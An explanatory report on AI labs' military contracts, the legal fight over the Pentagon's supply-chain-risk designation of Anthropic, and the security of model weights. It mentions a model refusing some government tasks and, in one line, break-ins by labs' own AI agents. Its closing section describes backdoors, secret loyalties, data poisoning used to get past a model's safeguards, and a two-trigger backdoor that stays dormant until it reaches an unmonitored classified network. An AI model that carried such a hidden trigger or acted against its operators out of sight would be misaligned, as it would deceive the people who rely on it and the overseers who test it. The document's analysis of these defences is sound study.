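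### What if the customer were a bank?

Several of these problems, including pressure over speed, refusals and precedent, come largely from selling powerful models to large organizations of any kind. A big bank would also want its model soon, and it would complain if the model refused to discuss money laundering with the bank's own investigators. It might forbid the lab to read its requests. If the lab made a version with fewer restrictions for one bank, other banks would ask for it too. A lab could treat all large customers the same way, with fixed tests before release and a minimum set of safeguards that no customer can negotiate away.

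The Pentagon has powers that a bank lacks. A bank that disliked a lab's terms could take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon can also declare the lab a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon can change some of the policies that determine what counts as a permitted use of its own weapons, whereas a bank has to obey laws and regulations that others write. Abuse at a bank would also be easier to expose, because regulators and courts can demand the bank's records and a lab engineer could report the abuse without revealing state secrets.

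Secrecy and punishment are the parts of the critics' case that are specific to the state, and a lab can do least about them. The lab's inability to see how its model is used is partly specific too. A bank could also hide its requests from the lab, but it couldn't use classification to hide them from everyone else, and a wrong answer in a military system may kill someone.

### Are the red lines real?

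Under the wording of Google's agreement, its AI isn't meant for mass surveillance inside the US or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, and "should not be used for" either. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* (2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called it "meaningless weasel words". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful use. He thinks OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance, but OpenAI has published only part of it, and the rest may undermine the guarantee.

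Limits that rest on existing law have their own gaps. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. The law can also change. OpenAI believed that its contract held the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful at the time of use. On that reading, if the government relaxed its rules on autonomous weapons, the contract's limits would loosen too.

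Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts show how illusory the labs' statements of values are. She noted that the labs were proclaiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to help the military with "autonomous systems". But that phrase could include an unarmed supply drone, so the agreements don't prove that any lab broke its word.

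Khlaaf thinks generative AI makes things up and is too inaccurate for choosing targets, and that the focus on red lines distracts from this bigger problem. A model could stay within every red line and still suggest a wrong target that an officer approves.

### Opposing the work and opposing the terms

Some critics object to the secrecy or the killing involved in military work and wouldn't accept a contract on any terms. The Common Dreams opinion essay *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* presents the labs' Pentagon contracts as a turn from ethics to greed and warns that secrecy keeps the public from knowing what the companies are building. More than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified AI work.

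Turner signed the employees' letter, but he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had written a 25-page proposal for contracts that would allow uses such as missile defense but prohibit untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control. Under the proposal, Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-seat review body to advise on contracts. The company's cloud division, which sells to the government, would hold two of the seats. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report.

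He therefore accepts much of the case for integration. He agrees that some military uses are worth supporting, and he hopes the armed forces will learn to monitor and contain dangerous models with help from government testers. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its AI anyway. But he thinks Google could have walked away, and that showing independence early might have helped it form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

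Turner rejects the idea that having influence inside a company is enough. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, came to prefer this approach after Google refused to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, and he doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that executives face the same pressure with less transparency and worse incentives, and that Hassabis's presence secured no binding limits in the classified deal. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on an AI safety forum, calls the outcome "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that something like this would not happen.

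Khlaaf also objects more to the terms of the work than to the work itself, since she and Myers West want the military to apply its established safety standards to AI. But she told The Intercept that it was "a worrying development" for private corporations to make wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails to put on a state's military. She and Turner could probably agree on independent assessors with access to classified systems. Until such assessors exist, Turner wants the lab to be able to say no, while Khlaaf doesn't think a company should have that power.

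## The Pentagon's case that the government should set the limits

The Pentagon agrees with Khlaaf that a company shouldn't decide what a state's armed forces may do. It wants the law to be the only limit on how it uses a model. Emil Michael made most of this case. He negotiated with Anthropic for three months and then wrote the memo that justified excluding the company. Anthropic's lawsuits made public his memo, his court declarations, Anthropic's side of the correspondence and some of his emails, so outsiders can check this part of the debate better than most.

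### Why officials want no limits beyond the law

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote in a post that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes the full post.

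This argument doesn't depend on officials being wiser than Amodei. If a company can forbid one use because of its values, it can forbid others. A supplier with different values might refuse to let its model help defend an ally, and people who support Anthropic's red lines might object to that refusal.

A supplier's rules can also hinder soldiers in an emergency. Michael said in a declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael saw the offer as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer with two minutes to respond to an attack may not have time to call the company for permission. Refusals can also get in the way without anyone intending it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used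 the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A unit under fire might not be able to wait for such a fix.

Michael's third point was that the law already covers the worst cases. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he emailed Anthropic asking it to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", and that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If officials accepted a supplier's ban on these uses anyway, the supplier would help decide what counted as "mass" surveillance or a "fully" autonomous weapon, and with eight suppliers the Pentagon could face eight sets of definitions.

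The Pentagon's last argument is that it can't fully inspect the product. Nobody can read a model's weights to find out everything it will refuse to do. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to match its own moral views. In July they told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). On this view, a signed contract isn't enough, because the company could agree to every term and still train the next version to refuse.

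These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do that. But the Pentagon also wanted to keep its contractors from using Claude in defense work, which required it to show that Claude was a security risk.

### From the January order to the March designation

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two red lines since March 2025, when it began using Claude Gov. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While that policy was in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of joining GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

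On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the request a general rule. In a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a policy that applied to all suppliers.

An operation abroad that month made things worse. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael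 identified no step it took to stop Claude from being used. Still, an official who heard about the remark had some reason to wonder what Anthropic would do next time.

Both sides also talked to the press. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained about the coverage in their emails.

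On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck later described the meeting in a declaration, and the government didn't dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

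The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the Pentagon can't do without it. Lin later cited this as a sign that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that a product can be vital even if its supplier is unreliable, and that this would be a reason to take control of the product. But forcing a company to keep supplying a model makes little sense if officials think the company might secretly tamper with the next version.

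Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

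The paperwork came afterward. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Michael had just called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", so it is hard to see why he would want a deal with the company. He may have thought a signed contract would remove the threat, but that would mean the Pentagon was worried more about the contract than about hidden changes to the model.

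Anthropic's conduct had faults too. On 27 February, as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, Amodei sent staff a memo that called OpenAI's agreed safeguards "safety theater" and dismissed much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them as lies. The memo leaked in early March. Anthropic was defending a principle, but it also had a commercial interest in discrediting a rival.

### The lawsuits

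Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, a 2010 defense procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

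On 26 March Lin suspended all the measures before her, but her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. From then on, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other.

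On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that officials had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, misread section 3252, and skipped required steps. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they won't work, but Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no such measures. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, did it instead. He said reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job.

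The government's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic had given evidence that it can't access a deployed model to change it or switch it off, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government offered nothing to contradict this.

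Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Michael responded on X that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

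### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether the risk finding was lawful and whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
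| Decision | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Was the risk finding lawful? | No | Yes |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No |

The courts' disagreement about risk comes mostly from the wording of the laws they applied. Lin read section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks, so it doesn't cover a company that openly argues over contract terms. The D.C. Circuit took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition quoted in Anthropic's later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates its own product when it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's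 *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report.

The courts also looked at different parts of the technology. Lin stressed that Anthropic has no control over a model once the Pentagon has installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim to the contrary by the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the judges thought it enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates. Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic shapes every new version, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

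The evidence that Anthropic could restrict Claude is stronger than the evidence that it ever obstructed the military. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to Claude's past refusals of government tasks. But the only such episode Lin described was the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version and no military users. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" in the future. Courts usually defer to the executive on predictions like that, and the majority did.

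The courts' disagreement about speech is harder to explain. Lin saw retaliation because the record contains no mention of distrust of Anthropic or of a supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public, and because the announcements attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, which Lin took as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have protected the company. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

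The two findings about Hegseth's motives are opposite partly because Lin was reviewing much harsher measures, including a government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. An exclusion limited to Pentagon work looks more like an ordinary choice of supplier. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so the difference in scope can't fully explain the opposite findings.

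The courts also differed on whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. Lin said Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation, because it could then have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterward were enough.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is a George H. W. Bush appointee. At the May hearing she said she saw no evidence of malice in Anthropic's conduct and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

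In her dissent, she argued that Congress passed the 2018 law to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

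Her argument explains what Congress was worried about better than it explains the words Congress chose. Congress had already limited section 3252 to adversaries, but in 2018 it wrote "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with her, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

Her warning about other companies matters for AI safety even if she is wrong about the statute. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so every lab manipulates its product in the majority's sense. National Law Review's note for contractors, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), points out that officials could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with government requirements. Officials must still find that the exclusion is necessary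 and that nothing less drastic would work. But a lab deciding how firmly to train a refusal into a government version of its model now has to consider that officials might treat the refusal as a security risk.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, Anthropic said the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, quoting Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). In its 18 November reply,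 the administration argued that the case raises no legal question of broad importance.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, though other federal agencies may use it.

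### Two replies to the Pentagon

Amodei argued in his emails to Michael that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Agencies legally buy data from brokers, and a few analysts could use it to study only a few people, but a model could combine the records of millions. Amodei also thought Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, so an official who meant to obey the law could still end up with a dossier on someone.

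The Pentagon can answer that Congress should fix gaps in the law. A contract clause protects people only while the government uses that supplier's model, so Anthropic's clause stopped protecting anyone when the Pentagon moved its work to other companies. Even before that, the clause was weak because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to enforce its policy, so it too relied on officials to keep their word. A written ban would at least have made an otherwise legal use a breach of contract, though someone would have had to find out about it.

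Even if the Pentagon doesn't plan to use Claude for mass surveillance, it objects to a ban that would let a company help decide borderline cases. The remark about the January operation suggested that such cases would come up. A narrower clause with agreed definitions, and a court or inspector general to settle disputes, might have met that objection. By 4 March the two sides were apparently close to agreeing on a text.

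Amodei's other reply was the reliability argument he also made in public. In an email of 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from how "these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Manufacturers routinely set limits based on how their products behave. An aircraft maker, for example, publishes a maximum load, and air forces take it seriously. But a pilot may exceed that limit in an emergency without the maker's permission, and the Pentagon wanted to keep that kind of freedom.

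Whether the Pentagon could judge Claude's limits for itself depends on its tests. Its own lawyers weakened its position by arguing that the models are too opaque to evaluate like hardware, since that opacity would also make it hard for officials to show that a model is safe to pick targets. Anthropic has a similar difficulty. It argued in court that the Pentagon's tests would catch hidden changes to a model, but it also warned that the same models can fail in ways that make them unfit for autonomous weapons. Both claims could be true, because a test can show that a model handles its planned tasks without ruling out a rare fatal error. Amodei said he based his judgment on Anthropic's training and testing, but the emails that Lin quotes contain no error rates.

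## Whether the state protects model weights better

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who may set limits on Claude, but someone who stole Claude's weights could ignore both. The thief could run the model without filters or monitoring and train away its refusals, and neither Anthropic nor the government could switch it off.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a nonprofit research organization, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Nobody can take back a stolen copy. If defense ties made theft much less likely, that would be a strong argument for them, especially for people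 who share Aschenbrenner's hope that a careful developer could use its lead to slow down.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels for AI labs, SL1 to SL5, based on the kinds of attacker each level could stop. It interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and lab staff. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each one.

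| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
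| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The judgments behind these levels are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

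SL4 and SL5 would change how a lab works. At SL4, the lab builds its critical safeguards into hardware, because it assumes that attackers know of software flaws nobody else has found. It uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the protected part of the chip processing it. It also vets its investors. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and the lab accepts an outage rather than connect an outside device to fix a fault. Copies that serve customers are an exception, and RAND said that protecting those to the same standard needed more research.

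RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. This may be because RAND's measures for SL5 call for protection equal to what the government gives its most closely held secrets, and because a company can't easily prepare for attacks it has never heard of. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

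Labs also have commercial reasons to stop short of SL5. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, points out that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A lab also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote this in 2025 to argue for a government program.

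### What the labs say they have reached

Labs rarely say where they stand on this scale. *Security*, an undated talk on data centers published by the research group FAR.AI, gives only estimates of their levels, and says that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Anthropic gave a fairly detailed account of its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on the company's own scale. It described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are so large. With hypothetical figures of two terabytes for the model and 10 megabits a second for the limit, copying the weights out would take more than 18 days, which would give the lab time to notice.

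Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, roughly the group SL3 is meant to stop. That leaves out the Chinese intelligence officers who worry Aschenbrenner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, promises to keep protections at least that strong. It says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary once models can stand in for the scarce experts who design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But it recommends SL4 for the whole industry and says the company can't commit to such recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but didn't lower any existing safeguard. The company has also started "moonshot" research projects on security. Its *Frontier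 Safety Roadmap* says that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its readiness, including against theft and sabotage of its models.

Nevo was harsher about two other labs. In 2025, Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties was to reach SL2, which doesn't cover insiders or crime syndicates. He wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. He was judging published plans, which may understate a lab's real defenses, and both companies may have changed them since.

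### What help the state has given

There is little public record of most forms of state help that people discuss. The clearest exceptions are the threat briefings in the July 2025 contracts, the Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic and the NSA's voluntary tests of models. But the NSA's tests examine what a model can do, which is different from attacking a lab's network to see whether its defenses hold.

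Nevo proposed quarterly "live-fire" exercises of that second kind, in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and an insider's login details. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommended that teams from the intelligence agencies test labs' security, which suggests that no regular program, or at least no public one, existed when they wrote.

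Nevo said in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against an attack that a state had made a top priority. He suggested that the government build one for tens of billions of dollars and run it with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

Meanwhile, a private nonprofit task force has started on the standards. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. Contributors included OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

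The government would have good reason to give all this help to a lab without a Pentagon contract, since the lab's weights would be just as useful to a foreign state. If protection depended on contracts, a lab that lost its contract in a dispute like Anthropic's could lose the protection too.

### What a clearance adds

Vetting is the best argument for a link between contracts and security. A classified contract is one way for a company to get its staff cleared, and government investigators can check an applicant against records that a private employer can't see.

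The task force tried to design a private substitute for government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for lab staff, with a disclosure form modeled on the government's. People at the upper levels would go through verified interviews, report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on their next job. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs. The draft calls this the closest private companies can get to government clearances, but leaves open whether it is strong enough.

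Vetting matters even more for know-how than for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an engineer from sharing methods from memory.

But clearances usually go to the people who need to see government secrets. At a lab, those are the engineers who support classified customers, and they may not be the ones who handle the next model's weights every day. Clearing everyone who handles those weights daily would also shrink the pool of people a lab can hire. Nevo suggests instead that federal agencies design screening for AI staff and that Congress change employment law where necessary. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for civilian nuclear operators as a precedent. Rules like these could cover a lab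 that does no defense work.

People with security clearances also leak secrets. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied NSA files and gave them to journalists in 2013. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted a former CIA software engineer of leaking them. Background checks can reveal debts or foreign ties, but they are much less useful for predicting who will later become angry with an employer.

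### The government's own breaches

RAND names several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The closest parallel to stolen weights is the NSA's loss of a set of hacking tools, which, like weights, were files that worked just as well for whoever copied them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers then built one of them into WannaCry, ransomware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

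Hackers also stole records from the clearance system. In 2015 the government disclosed that they had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The files listed applicants' relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which is information a spy would want about people who guard secrets.

These cases are old, and agencies may have improved since. Intelligence agencies are also under constant attack from some of the best hackers in the world, and a lab facing the same attackers might have done worse. Labs have fewer known thefts, but this is weak evidence of better security if most state hacking operations never become public. Still, the breaches show that moving a model onto classified systems is not enough by itself to keep its weights safe.

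### Whose servers hold the weights

Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it would be "a big deal" if the labs had given the government their raw weights, because officials could then do much more than use the models. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes an Anthropic official's response, "we do not share our model weights". OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the site's questions about their contracts.

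Later disclosures, including OpenAI's cloud-only terms, Google's API access and the court record on Claude, suggest that the Pentagon uses closed models without owning a copy. The weights probably sit in a cloud company's classified data center, on machines the lab no longer controls. This isn't certain, because the government has published only parts of the contracts. The Pentagon can keep its own copies of open-weight models, but there is no need to steal those because they are free to download.

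The risk of theft depends on how many places hold the weights and how well the people at each place guard them, not on who owns the copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around good security. One of its examples is a laptop stolen from a Department of Veterans Affairs employee, which held personal data on 17.5 million people. RAND also mentions two leaks of leading AI models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta's leak began with copies it had given to approved researchers, and Mistral's with copies it had given to a customer.

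Classified hosting requires extra copies of the weights, because a secret network can't send requests to a lab's ordinary servers. Guarding each copy well is expensive. The SL5 draft confines each "weight enclave", the isolated zone that holds the weights, to a single building with shielded racks and strict limits on outgoing data, so a second site means building all of that again.

### An invented example

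The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose a lab keeps its weights at one site, where the chance of theft is 2% a year. If it keeps copies at *n* sites, each with the same annual risk *p*, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Where the weights are | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2.0% |
| Four sites at 2% each | 7.8% |
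| Four sites at 0.5% each | 2.0% |
| The lab's site at 2%, three classified sites at 0.5% each | 3.5% |
| One site at 0.5% | 0.5% |

Storing model weights at four sites instead of one nearly quadruples the risk of theft. If the state then cuts the risk at each site to a quarter, the total risk is about the same as it was with one site. Integration reduces the risk only if better security at each site more than offsets the risk from the extra copies.

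The fourth case is probably closest to current Pentagon contracts. Military security rules apply to the classified servers, so those copies may be very well guarded, but security at the lab's own site doesn't change. Even if the three classified sites were perfectly secure, the total would still be 2%. To lower it further, the state has to help protect the site where the lab trains its models. The last case, in which the state helps and there are no extra copies, gives the best result.

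Real sites aren't independent, since they may share software, suppliers and administrators. If each site's own risk is 2%, this overlap puts the chance of at least one theft below 7.8%, because thefts would tend to happen together. But spies choose their targets, so one badly run site could matter more than the average across sites. The added risk also depends on where the lab already keeps its weights. Three well-guarded classified sites would add little risk for a lab that already serves commercial customers from dozens of data centers, but a lot for one that keeps its newest model in a single building.

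### Tampering

An attacker might prefer to change what the model does instead of stealing its weights. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They think sabotage is fairly easy to catch, because the model does worse on tests. Ordinary testing can also catch some subversion, such as a political slant. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until a particular phrase or situation triggers it. A secret loyalty, in which the model pursues someone else's interests across many situations without any trigger, would be the hardest to find. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models weren't capable enough for that, though the 2026 break-ins by labs' own agents suggest that models are gaining some of the necessary skills.

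Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into a lab. Labs train on text from the public internet, so an attacker can publish poisoned text there. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used them to train its R1 model, and he could then get past the model's safeguards. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same as the models grew, and the larger models were trained on more data, which makes 250 documents harder to find. Frontier models are much bigger than those in the experiment, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

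Defense work makes tampering with a model more attractive. A foreign intelligence service could gain far more from a model that underestimates its country's missiles when American analysts ask than from one that gives wrong answers about cooking.

The lab is best placed to prevent a backdoor or find it early, because it can filter the training data, record where the data came from, and examine the weights directly. But Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor with two triggers, one of them a company name or government term that never appears in the lab's tests. A model with this backdoor could behave normally until it reached a classified network, where the lab may be unable to watch it. Then only the people running that network could notice a problem, and they would have to be monitoring the model's answers.

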